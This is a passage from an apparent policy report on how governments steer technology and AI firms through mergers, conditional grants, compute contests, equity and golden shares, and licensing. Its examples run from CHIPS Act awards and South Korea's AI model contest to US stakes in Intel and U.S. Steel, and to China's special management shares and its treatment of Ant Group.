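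In a roughly comparable Japanese case, NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM businesses in 1999, the same year as the Korean merger, in a company later called Elpida. Elpida also received public support in a slump, but it went bankrupt in 2012 and Micron bought it. Hynix, another merged memory maker in the same market, survived, which suggests that merging was not the decisive factor. Its creditors' patience and SK's later investment probably mattered more.

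ICL and CII are just as difficult to judge, because IBM beat almost everyone. General Electric and RCA, both much larger than ICL, left the computer business in 1970 and 1971. An independent ICT might well have failed sooner. The merger clearly harmed ICL in one way, by leaving it to support two incompatible families of computers while it paid for a third. A government considering a merger can check for this problem in advance by asking whose product will survive, who will support the other company's customers, and how long that will take.

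Comparing Japan's results with Britain's is unfair to Britain and may overstate the advantage of cooperation over merger. Governments tend to push weak companies together, so merged companies may do badly even if merging helped them. Fujitsu and Hitachi were parts of strong electrical groups, which is partly why they could refuse MITI. They also had a protected home market and a state-backed company that bought their computers and leased them to customers. Britain and France likewise combined their mergers with grants and public orders, so no one can separate the effect of the merger from that of the money.

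Cohere can at least be compared with Mistral, a French developer that sells to the same kind of customer and has stayed independent. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of €21 billion, or about C$33.7 billion, according to BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026), which is close to Cohere's valuation in October. Cohere's value has risen faster since September 2025, when investors valued it at $7 billion and Mistral at $14 billion, but these figures reflect investors' hopes more than the quality of either company's models. If Cohere does better than Mistral, its backers will probably credit the merger, although billions of dollars in new capital would explain it at least as well.

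## How much control do subsidies and public contracts buy?

Canada will pay for its Cohere shares in stages because a government has the most influence over a company before it hands over the money. Governments have used conditional grants in the same way to influence where companies build factories, what they research and how they train AI models. But companies rarely give up something they value more than the grant.

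### The terms of a CHIPS Act award

The CHIPS Act gave the US Commerce Department $39 billion to subsidise semiconductor factories and equipment. By January 2025 the department had promised $30.7 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans to 19 companies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*.

The CHIPS Program Office's *Protecting U.S. Taxpayers* (2023) sets out the usual terms. The Commerce Department pays in instalments as the company reaches milestones in building, hiring and production. If the company misses the project's start or completion date, the department can gradually take back up to the whole award. Companies must report on their progress, generally at least twice a year, and the law forbids them to spend the grant on dividends or share buybacks.

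A company that receives more than $150 million must also share part of any unexpectedly high returns with the government. The department tries to pay only as much as a project needs to go ahead, so applicants have a reason to forecast low profits and ask for more. The sharing rule discourages this because a company that forecasts too low may have to pay some of the difference later. For example, a company might predict that its factory will bring in $10 billion and agree to hand over half of anything above $12 billion. If the factory brings in $14 billion, the company owes $1 billion.

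Two further conditions apply to the company's activities outside the subsidised factory. For ten years, the company may not materially expand its chipmaking capacity in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with some exceptions. It also may not do joint research on sensitive technology with certain foreign organisations, or license such technology to them. A company that breaks either condition must repay the full grant with interest, according to Crowell & Moring's *Final Rule from Commerce on National Security Guardrails for CHIPS Act Funding*.

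Intel, the largest recipient, signed its agreement for up to $7.86 billion in November 2024. Tech Monitor reports that the payments depended on milestones such as completing factories, developing new manufacturing processes and winning outside customers. Intel also had to spend at least $35 billion on semiconductor research in the United States between 2024 and 2028. Most of these conditions required things Intel already wanted to do. Grants also cover only a small part of a factory's cost. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, received $6.6 billion towards an investment of more than $65 billion in Arizona, so it still had to justify the project to its shareholders.

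GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), an August report by Congress's audit office, counted 49 projects at 24 companies. The Commerce Department had paid out $13.1 billion, and by April the companies had met every required milestone on time, though they were behind on some others, according to Manufacturing Dive. This is a good record, but it may partly reflect extended deadlines, because the department had amended the awards of 14 companies, changing milestones among other terms.

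### Why the threat wears off

Suppose a government promises a company $1 billion in ten equal payments. Before the first payment, the company could lose the full $1 billion by breaking the agreement. After the ninth, officials can withhold only $100 million. They may have a legal right to reclaim the other $900 million, but the company has already spent it on concrete and machinery, and it knows that demanding the money back could stop the project the officials wanted.

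The government at least gets a factory that nobody can move. It has less influence over promises that outlast the payments, such as staying out of China for ten years, because the company will keep them only if it believes the government would demand its money back.

Companies are least likely to believe a threat to withhold money when the government cannot let them fail. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a "soft budget constraint". Managers who expect a rescue take less care to avoid needing one. In South Korea, the banks that had threatened to cut off LG's credit were rescuing Hynix less than three years later. Intel lost almost $19 billion in 2024 and postponed its first Ohio factory, originally due in 2025, to 2030 or later. The Commerce Department could have held back the remaining money until Intel caught up. But Intel was the only American company that could make the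 most advanced processors, and in August 2025 the government turned the unpaid grants into shares instead. It also gave up its rights to reclaim the $2.2 billion it had already paid and to share in the profits.

The European Union partly avoids this problem because the government that grants a subsidy does not alone decide whether to recover it. The EU treaties generally forbid member states to give selected companies an advantage that distorts competition and trade between members. A government that wants to subsidise a chip factory must therefore notify the European Commission and wait for approval, unless the aid is small or falls into an exempt category. If the government pays without approval, or the company misuses the money, the Commission can order the government to recover it with interest. Ireland spent eight years resisting such an order to collect €13 billion in tax from Apple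 and lost in 2024. The Commission also asks for commitments before it approves aid. In August 2024 it let Germany give €5 billion to a TSMC-led factory in Dresden, which had agreed to share unexpectedly high profits with Germany and to put European orders first in a shortage. But these rules exist to protect competition, so they would do little to help a government attach safety conditions to an AI grant.

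### Paying rivals to do research together

Governments can also subsidise a group of companies on condition that they cooperate. In 1976 Japan's industry ministry, MITI, brought Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba into a four-year project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), the fitting of far more circuits onto each chip. The project cost roughly ¥70 billion, and MITI covered about 40 percent with loans that the companies had to repay only if the results made money. About a hundred researchers from the rival companies shared one laboratory, where they concentrated on problems that all five companies faced and whose solutions none could sell directly, such as how to print finer circuits on silicon. The companies did most of the remaining work in their own laboratories.

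Japanese companies led the world in memory chips within a few years of the project's end. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to MITI, because the companies were investing heavily anyway and the national telephone company ran its own chip programme with three of them.

American chipmakers responded in 1987 with Sematech, a research consortium of 14 companies. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year and the members roughly matched it, but the members largely set the agenda. They had planned to develop manufacturing methods together, but they were reluctant to share their best ones and soon shifted most of the effort to helping American makers of chipmaking equipment.

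In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared research spending by members of the Sematech consortium with that of other American chipmakers, before and after 1987. They estimated that members' spending fell by about $300 million a year, three times the federal contribution. It should have risen if the consortium had committed its members to extra work.

Less spending need not mean less progress, because members that shared results no longer had to repeat each other's experiments. But if sharing saved them so much, they would probably have paid for Sematech without the government. They later did so, when the consortium gave up federal funding after 1996 and continued on its members' money. (The estimate has a weakness, which is that companies chose whether to join. Most of the members were large, and they might have cut their research for other reasons.)

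### Do industrial subsidies work?

Economists used to judge subsidies by comparing subsidised industries with unsubsidised ones, and often found that the subsidised ones did worse. But subsidies, like government-backed mergers, tend to involve companies that were already weak, so a poor result does not prove that the money failed. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) reviews newer studies that try to correct for this. Their results are more favourable than those of the older work, though they depend heavily on the programme.

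In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, Lane studied South Korea's drive to build up heavy industry between 1973 and 1979. President Park Chung-hee feared that the United States would withdraw its troops and wanted the country to be able to make its own weapons. State-controlled banks lent cheaply to industries such as steel, shipbuilding and electronics, which Park had chosen largely for military reasons and not simply because they were expected to do best. Lane compared their growth with that of other Korean manufacturing before and after 1973. The favoured industries' output roughly doubled relative to the others, and they kept their lead after the programme wound down. Industries that bought their products also benefited. The comparison may overstate the gain to the country as a whole, because cheap loans to the favoured industries could have left less credit for everyone else.

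Branstetter, Li and Ren reached a much gloomier conclusion about China in *Picking Winners?* (2022). They used the annual reports of listed Chinese companies and estimated each company's productivity, meaning how much it produced from a given amount of labour and capital. Direct subsidies to listed companies rose from about $4 billion in 2007 to $29 billion in 2018. If anything, the subsidies went to less productive companies, which then fell further behind. Even subsidies meant for research or new equipment were not associated with faster productivity growth, though subsidised companies employed more people.

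The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. An industry can double its output without using labour and capital more efficiently. South Korea was also far behind the technological leaders in 1973 and could grow quickly by importing known methods, whereas many Chinese companies had already done this by 2007. The Chinese study also cannot fully separate the effect of subsidies from officials' choice of companies, since many companies that were already declining when they were subsidised would keep declining. However, companies in both countries seem to have supplied what officials rewarded. South Korean companies built the heavy industry Park wanted, while Chinese local officials often wanted to protect jobs.

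### South Korea's contest

South Korea now subsidises AI developers through a contest. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. It planned to eliminate one every six months, and wanted a model that performed at least 95 percent as well as the world's leading models. *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that the early support included either 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 1,024 older H100s, along with training data worth tens of billions of won. Naver and SK Telecom got no free chips at first because the ministry was renting chips from them. Since each round of support lasts only about six months, the ministry can withhold the next round.

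In return, it mainly demands independence from foreign technology. A team may use open-source tools, but it must train its model from scratch instead of adapting someone else's, be able to run and improve the model without outside control, and disclose what it borrowed. Digital Today reports that ten outside experts checked the teams' technical papers and training logs. Few governments have looked this closely at how companies build their models. Safety counted for much less. In the first round, officials tested it as part of a benchmark worth 10 points out of 100, which also covered subjects such as mathematics.

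In January 2026 the ministry enforced its main condition by disqualifying Naver Cloud, which had scored well enough to advance but had used open-source encoders without retraining them from scratch. Encoders are the components that turn images and sound into numbers a model can process. The ministry also dropped NC AI, which had scored poorly. *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Naver accepted the decision and said it would not try to rejoin. *Backlash after 'Team Korea AI' loses in first round* (The Financial News, 2026) reports that NC AI and the internet company Kakao also said they were not interested when the ministry advertised the vacant place. The ministry could remove Naver, which had its own chips and customers, from the contest but couldn't make it build its models differently.

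Motif Technologies, a much smaller company, took the place. It received 768 B200 chips and promised to publish its weights and code, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Technologies Selected in Additional Dokpamo Call, Aiming for "World-Class AI" (Comprehensive)*. In August the ministry eliminated Motif as well, even though its model scored 47 on an international index of model performance, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Evaluations by experts and users accounted for 60 of the 100 points, and the ministry said Motif had done less well on practical use, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI*. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif objected and asked to see the detailed scores and criteria. There are good reasons to reward usefulness as well as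 test results, but a team that doesn't know why it lost points can't tell what the ministry wants it to change.

By September the ministry doubted that the contest could produce a model good enough to matter. It now plans a separate project that will invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money in one or more companies in exchange for equity. Most of the money is for 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. The companies must raise matching private funds, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Vice minister Ryu Je-myung said it was unrealistic to compete on equal terms with the richest American companies and that the aim was to come close to the best Chinese models, according to *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026).

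The contest continues, and the ministry expects to name two finalists in February 2027 and start the new project in March, as Lee (2026) reports in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. It had considered giving the larger sum to the finalists. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament in October that this would have looked like favouritism, so the ministry decided to hold an open call and buy equity instead of giving grants. He added that failure could seriously affect the whole economy, according to 서 (2026) in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*. He may be right, but his warning also gives the chosen companies leverage, because officials will find it much harder to cut off a venture they have called vital to the nation than to drop one of five teams.

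Companies that lose one competition can also find public money elsewhere. South Korea's government will launch free public AI services on 15 December, built by teams led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). KT and Kakao had not won places in the original contest.

### Japan and Britain ask for less

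Since 2024, Japan has subsidised computing power for AI developers through GENIAC, a programme that the economy ministry runs with NEDO, a public agency that funds technology. Developers apply with a plan for a model and its commercial use, and they share some of what they learn with each other. They can adapt existing models. NEDO's *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発* describes a project by Asilla, which makes software for security cameras. Asilla is adapting Qwen3.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with its own collection of eight million clips of unusual events. South Korea's ministry would have disqualified the project for building on an existing model. Japan's approach gets useful products sooner and more cheaply, but it leaves the country dependent on foreign companies to publish the next good model.

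Britain gives researchers and small companies time on public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. They apply with a particular project and get access for a limited period, for that project only. The main penalty for misuse is losing access. In 2025 the government also set up a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies. Neither scheme gives ministers much influence over the country's leading AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google and does not need the money.

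### When would a compute grant change a developer's mind?

A developer will accept a grant's conditions if the grant is worth more to it than what it gives up by complying. *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억* (안, 2026) reports that South Korea's ministry values six months' use of 1,000 B200 chips at about 40 billion won per team. That is roughly $59 million for a full year. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, and its spending has grown a great deal since. Even at the 2024 rate, a full year of the Korean grant would have covered only about three days of OpenAI's computing.

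Suppose a government offers this grant to a developer that agrees to hold back its next model for two months of safety testing. In February 2026 Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of about $14 billion a year, or $2.3 billion every two months. If the delay cost it 3 percent of those sales, it would lose about $70 million, more than the grant. For a start-up with hardly any customers and $20 million a year to spend on computing, the grant would roughly quadruple the computing budget, and the delay would cost little. The condition would therefore influence the start-up, whose model is probably less dangerous, and have almost no effect on the company the government was worried about.

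The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic that month was a real test of the same kind, since the company risked losing an agreement worth less than 1 percent of its revenue.

A government could offer a much larger grant. South Korea has set aside 3.9 trillion won (about $2.9 billion) for chips in its new project, an amount that even a leading developer would take seriously. But a ministry that spends this much wants a successful model quickly, so it may be reluctant to insist on a delay for testing. Governments may have more influence when they control something that developers can't easily buy, such as a grid connection for a new data centre. A developer that would have to wait three years for electricity might accept a two-month delay in return for getting it sooner.

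## What does a government gain by holding shares?

A government loses the influence a grant gives it once the company has spent the money, but it can keep shares for as long as the company exists. Since January 2025 the US government has acquired shares, or rights to buy shares, in dozens of companies, and Trump has talked of adding OpenAI. Most of these holdings could make money for taxpayers but give officials little say over what the companies do.

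### Profits and votes

Ordinary shares carry both cash-flow rights and control rights, but a government can hold either kind of right without the other. Suppose a company pays its shareholders $500 million a year in dividends, and its directors want to move a factory abroad.

| The state's holding | Yearly dividend | Votes | Power over the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent in ordinary shares | $50 million | 10 percent | Can vote against directors who support the move |
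| 10 percent in non-voting shares | $50 million | None | None |
| 10 percent in ordinary shares, plus a golden share with a veto | $50 million | 10 percent | Can forbid the move |
| The golden share alone | None | None | Can forbid the move |

A state that accepts non-voting shares also gives other investors more voting power. For example, if the state holds 10 percent of a company in non-voting shares, an investor with 46 percent has 46 of every 90 votes and can choose the board. The other shareholders could outvote that investor if the state's shares carried votes.

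British governments made golden shares popular in the 1980s, when they privatised companies such as Rolls-Royce but wanted to keep them out of foreign hands. A golden share protects a company only while ministers are willing to use it. In 1989 Britain gave up its golden share in the carmaker Jaguar more than a year early, and Ford bought the company. The EU's Court of Justice has since struck down several golden shares because they put off investors from other member states. Chinese internet companies have issued a version called special management shares, and the one-euro stake that Germany plans to take in Cohere is similar. A government can use its veto to block the decisions it covers, but not to make managers build something they don't want to.

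### Intel

In August 2025 Intel announced that the government would buy 9.9 percent of the company for $8.9 billion, through 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each. The money was existing funding, made up of $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that the Commerce Department had already promised Intel and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, reports that about a third of the shares are in escrow until Intel meets milestones under that programme.

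The government's purchase of Intel shares made it the company's largest shareholder but gave it no board seat or special right to information. The government must also vote with Intel's directors, with limited exceptions. This leaves it in a weaker position than if it had no votes, because it adds 9.9 percent of the votes to the directors' side. If everyone voted and no exception applied, an investor who wanted to replace the board would need the votes of more than half of all Intel's shares. If the government's shares carried no votes, about 45 percent would be enough.

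The deal does give Intel a reason to keep its factories. If Intel owns less than 51 percent of its foundry business, which makes chips for Intel and other companies, a five-year warrant lets the government buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share. At early December's price of about $60, the warrant would be worth roughly $9 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. But it would be worth nothing if the price fell below $20, and Intel is most likely to sell its factories when it is in trouble.

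In return, the government gave up conditions that had given it some control. It dropped its claims on the earlier grant and on the profits, as well as the project milestones in the CHIPS Act agreement. The act's limits on dividends, share buybacks and foreign expansion still apply.

The deal has done well as an investment. Intel's shares traded at $59.70 around midday on 4 December 2026 (*Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains*, International Business Times, 2026). At that price the whole holding, including the shares in escrow, is worth about $25.9 billion, a gain of $17 billion on paper. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) calculates that the holding was worth about $61 billion at Intel's record close on 22 June and $24 billion on 6 November. In July Trump said that the government had made $60 or $70 billion, but even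 at the June record the gain was only about $52 billion.

It is unclear how much of this gain the government caused. Mark Malek, whose firm owns Intel shares, says in *Trump backlash adds new risks to the stocks the government owns* (Rami and Griffin, 2026) that the government's investment turned the company around. But Arm and Marvell, two other chip companies, also reached records in June and then lost more than half their value, so investors' changing hopes for AI probably caused much of the price movement.

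The government pressed Intel hard for the shares. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) summarises court papers obtained by WIRED magazine. Early in August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. Later that month David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". Shapiro accepted that the board could refuse, but warned of consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, yet the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won the immediate release of the grants.

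If the notes of that call are accurate, the government put more pressure on Intel to get the shares than it can now exert by owning them. A shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing to undo the deal, and a federal court in Delaware will hear the case on 10 December.

### U.S. Steel

The government's golden share in U.S. Steel is almost the opposite of its Intel stake. It pays nothing, but since June 2025 it has given the president a veto over a long list of decisions. Without his consent, U.S. Steel may not:

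- cut or delay the roughly $11 billion that its new owner, Nippon Steel, promised to invest by 2028
- close or idle its American plants before agreed dates, apart from normal temporary stoppages
- move production or jobs abroad
- move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or its legal home out of the United States
- change its name
- make certain acquisitions or changes to where it buys its materials

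The president can also appoint one director. The company's charter gives these powers to Trump by name while he is in office, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments after that.

The veto power affected a company decision within three months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while continuing to pay the roughly 800 workers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to prevent this, and the company reversed its decision without a formal veto. In December U.S. Steel announced that it would restart a blast furnace at Granite City because it expected enough demand, so the intervention may have cost the company little. In a long slump, the government could use the same power to force it to keep a loss-making plant open.

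This kind of control may be spreading. Smitson wrote in *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals* (October 2026) that a new Pentagon stake in a tungsten business also looks like a golden share.

### MP Materials and the quantum companies

The Pentagon's $400 million investment in MP Materials came with two guarantees that probably matter more than the shares. For ten years the company will receive at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the rare-earth material used in strong magnets. The market price was roughly half that when the parties signed in July 2025. If the market price is $60, the Pentagon pays the other $50 a kilogram, or $50 million for every 1,000 tonnes. The Pentagon must also buy all the magnets from a large new factory for ten years, at a price that guarantees the company a minimum profit, though MP may sell some to other customers.

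CFR's *The Shareholder State* explains why a shareholding would not have been enough. A mining company with plenty of capital can still fail if it has no committed customers, or if Chinese producers flood the market and push prices below its costs. JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs agreed to finance the new factory with $1 billion, almost certainly in large part because of the guaranteed income. The government could have offered the same guarantees without buying shares, but the shares let taxpayers benefit if the company they are protecting becomes valuable.

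The government's stakes in quantum computing companies are much less settled. In a single week in May 2026, the Commerce Department announced deals with nine companies, including IBM and the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, using CHIPS Act money. According to Roytburg, these deals are closer to term sheets, which outline what the parties intend to sign, than to finished agreements. Nobody knows yet which design of quantum computer will work best, so backing nine companies is safer than backing one. But any company left out must compete with nine that have public money.

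### Forty companies and no official list

Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, puts the number of companies at 40 in November 2026. The figure comes from the *Government Ownership Dashboard* of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes the stakes. The dashboard includes pending deals and unused warrants, so the government does not yet own shares in all 40. It leaves out investments by the Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a federal agency that Congress authorised in 2018 to buy minority stakes, mainly to support projects abroad. In July, CFR's *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, which includes the DFC, counted 30 deals worth $26.7 billion, a third of it in Intel.

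The departments have relied on a mix of laws. *When Washington Takes a Stake*, an August overview by the investment bank Jefferies, attributes 22 of 37 deals to the Commerce Department, which mostly used the CHIPS Act. The Energy Department took shares and warrants when it renegotiated old loans. The Defense Department has used its Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies that matter for defence. If the Delaware court decides that the CHIPS Act does not allow the Intel purchase, the stakes in IBM and GlobalFoundries will be in doubt too. The Senate's version of the next defence bill would authorise some of these investments, limit the size of each one and require checks for conflicts of interest.

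Outsiders can examine the Intel deal because listed companies must publish their important contracts. Private companies such as Vulcan Elements, which makes magnets, don't have to, and the government publishes no complete list of its deals. Federal budget rules count share purchases as spending, so no budget document shows the rise in Intel's value. During the 2008 financial crisis, by contrast, Congress gave the bank rescue fund its own inspector general, who reported every quarter, and a separate oversight panel.

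### A share of sales to China

The government can also claim part of a company's income without holding shares in it. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China, in return for export licences. The companies had adapted these weaker chips to comply with earlier export limits. In December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a much stronger chip, the H200, in return for 25 percent of the sales.

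Both arrangements had an obvious legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. In January 2026 the government turned the 25 percent into a tariff, which is formally a tax on imports. It charges the tariff when chips from Taiwanese factories pass through the United States on their way to China.

The 15 percent deal cannot have raised much. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of the chips it covered in the quarter that ended in October 2025, partly because Beijing discouraged companies from buying them, so the government's share would have been about $7.5 million. Larger sales would create a conflict of interest, because the officials who decide whether a chip is too dangerous to export would raise $250 million for the government with every $1 billion of H200s they approve. If the chips would seriously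 help the Chinese army, the payment does not reduce that danger. Nor does taking a share strengthen the administration's argument for such sales, which is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

### Are the stakes a good idea?

Supporters argue that taxpayers who pay for a company's recovery should share in it. The Intel stake has done this far better than a grant would have. But the government also lost more than $10 billion on General Motors, so one good purchase like Intel is a poor guide to returns from the other 39 companies.

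Employ America's *Evaluating a new tool* adds that shares can be patient capital. A company has to repay a loan on schedule even if its factory has not opened, whereas a shareholder can wait for a return. This helps companies whose technology works but has not yet brought in much revenue. The argument applies less to Intel, which would otherwise have received most of the same money as grants that it did not have to repay.

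CEPA also expects public stakes to attract private investors. CFR's *How the Government Invests* counted $4.75 billion of additional investment alongside the first 16 deals. The head of TechMet, a mining investor partly owned by the DFC, told Barron's that American involvement was a major selling point when the company raised $180 million from Qatar. Neither fact shows how much these investors would have put in without the government's involvement.

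There is little evidence so far that the shares themselves made companies invest more. Intel promised no new factories in its announcement, which described an expansion of more than $100 billion that was already under way. MP Materials did commit to a new factory, but it also had a guaranteed buyer.

Share prices usually rose at first and then varied widely. MP Materials more than doubled within five weeks, but by late August 2026 it had fallen by about a quarter from that level. Trilogy Metals, a Canadian mining company, rose from $2.09 to $10.60 within days and was back at $3.62 by August. Lithium Americas had lost roughly half its value by then, according to Jefferies. Jefferies thinks shares hold their gains when a deal secures a company's income, but not when it mainly dilutes existing owners. A high share price does not prove that a stake serves the public, because investors will also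 pay more for a company they expect officials to favour.

There is some reason to expect a government to help companies in which it holds shares. The Trilogy deal included approval of a road that the company needed to reach its mining claims in Alaska, so the government raised the value of its own investment by granting a permit. Shapiro told Intel to consider how useful the administration's support would be with customers, and Intel's shares reached a record high after Trump announced that Apple would work with the company. A rival without a government stake cannot count on such help.

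Critics also worry about the president's own interests. Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, according to Roytburg. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says a trust run by his children holds his assets. *The Trump Transaction Tax* (DeHaven, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal investigation in which several chief executives and directors said they believed donations brought access to Trump. This is evidence only of what executives believe, but companies that believe it will spend money on political connections whether or not it is true.

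Klaassen's main objection is that the government has no plan for selling its shares. Unlike the stake it took when it rescued General Motors, its recent stakes generally have no natural end. One exception is Westinghouse, which builds nuclear reactors. The government can force it to list on the stock market if it is worth more than $30 billion, which would make the stake easier to sell.

A change of government may not end the practice. Mueller (2026), in *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too*, reports that progressives are already considering how to use such stakes for their own goals. Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, also plan to scrutinise companies close to Trump, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Eye Trump’s Stakes in Companies* (2026). Intel's contract would still limit how a Democratic president could vote the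 shares, but not the president's power over tariffs, export licences and military orders that affect the company.

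## How does China direct its private technology companies?

China's government directs some private technology companies, mostly those that carry news and video, through small shareholdings that come with a seat on the board. In April 2021 three Chinese state groups paid 2 million yuan, about $300,000, for 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese company, and got a director with power over what its apps publish. The US government, by contrast, owns nearly a tenth of Intel and has no seat on its board. China's government also directs companies in which it owns little or nothing, because they need its licences and its permission to list on a stock exchange.

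### Special management shares

China's golden shares are called special management shares. *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a brief by the corporate data provider Sayari, traces them to a 2013 reform proposal by Xi Jinping. The proposal aimed to let media companies grow with private and foreign money while the state kept some control. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups to ask for at least 1 percent of a company, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, told online news services to adopt the system.

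State bodies normally buy shares in a Chinese subsidiary instead of the parent company. Chinese law largely bars foreign-owned companies from holding online publishing licences, so internet groups with foreign shareholders keep the licences in a Chinese subsidiary. A state body that owns 1 percent of that subsidiary can influence the group's apps.

The ByteDance terms are the best documented, because the Financial Times saw the unit's charter. The state groups could nominate one of three directors, and chose Wu Shugang, a Communist Party official who had run the CAC's division for online commentary. Wu had a vote on strategy, mergers, the use of profits and the top three executives' jobs and pay, though the other directors could outvote him on some matters. He had much more power over content. The unit could not appoint or dismiss its chief censor without his approval, and he could chair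 its content safety committee or choose its chair.

| Company | State purchase | What documents or the company disclose | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 1 percent of its main Chinese unit, 2021 | A director who must approve the chief censor | Whether he has any influence over TikTok |
| Weibo | 1 percent of a domestic unit, 2020 | A director with a veto over some content and financing decisions | How often he uses the veto |
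| Alibaba | 1 percent of a Guangzhou unit, 2023 | A new director called Zhou Mo | That he is the CAC official of the same name |
| Kuaishou, a video app | 1 percent of its main Chinese unit, 2022 | A new director; the company says the state shareholder has no veto | What the director can do |

These documents show what powers the state acquired, but not how it used them. Nobody has published a case of a state director blocking a decision. Chinese officials could already order ByteDance to remove a video before the state owned any shares in the company, so the shares probably helped mainly by giving officials someone inside ByteDance who hears about its plans early.

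Sayari repeats press reports that China bought into ByteDance in response to Trump's first attempt to force a sale of TikTok. The timing fits, but China could already block the sale through its export controls. ByteDance says the Chinese unit has no visibility into its global business. The Wire China recounts that TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, told Congress in March 2023 that the Communist Party does not control the app. Both have an interest in denying state control whether or not it exists, but the charter terms described by the Financial Times do concern the Chinese apps, which is consistent with their denials.

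Companies had some room to bargain over these shares. In early 2023 Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, was pushing to sell the 1 percent stake to a government body in its home city of Shenzhen rather than to the CAC's fund in Beijing. Sayari found that a company tied to the CAC bought into a Tencent subsidiary that October, so Tencent seems to have failed.

### Ant Group

The government relied very little on shareholding in its treatment of Ant Group, the finance company behind the payment app Alipay. China's national pension fund held just under 3 percent of Ant, while Jack Ma, who founded Ant and the online retailer Alibaba, controlled more than half of the votes.

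Ant Group planned to list in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020 and raise more than $34 billion, which would have been a world record. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, gave a speech in Shanghai accusing Chinese banks of having a "pawnshop" mentality and regulators of stifling innovation. On 2 November four regulators summoned Ma and two of Ant's executives. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, and Ant withdrew its Hong Kong listing too. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi Jinping had made the decision personally.

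Regulators had reason to worry about Ant. It had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only around 2 percent of its lending on its own books. Banks supplied most of the rest and would have taken most of the losses if borrowers stopped paying. Draft rules published on the day of the meeting would have made online lenders fund at least 30 percent of loans they made jointly with banks. Applied to all of Ant's consumer loans, that requirement would have raised its share from roughly 34 billion yuan to about 510 billion. But regulators already knew about this business when they approved the listing in October, so the speech probably affected at least the timing.

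In December 2020 regulators told Ant Group to return to its origins in payments and to overhaul its lending, insurance and investment businesses. In April 2021 they required it to become a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision, which meant holding more capital. In January 2023 Ant announced that Jack Ma's share of the votes would fall from over 50 percent to 6.2 percent. He had controlled the votes through a company that managed other shareholders' stakes, and he kept his own claim on profits. Ant presented the change as its own decision, and regulators published no order for it. Six months later regulators fined the group 7.12 billion yuan, just under $1 billion. Ant then offered to buy back some shares at a price that valued it at about $79 billion, a quarter of the value expected in 2020.

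The state thus changed who controlled Ant, how it lent and when it could raise money, without buying a controlling share. Its methods worked because Ant could not operate without financial licences. They also cost ordinary investors, including the pension fund, a lot of money.

### DeepSeek's shareholders

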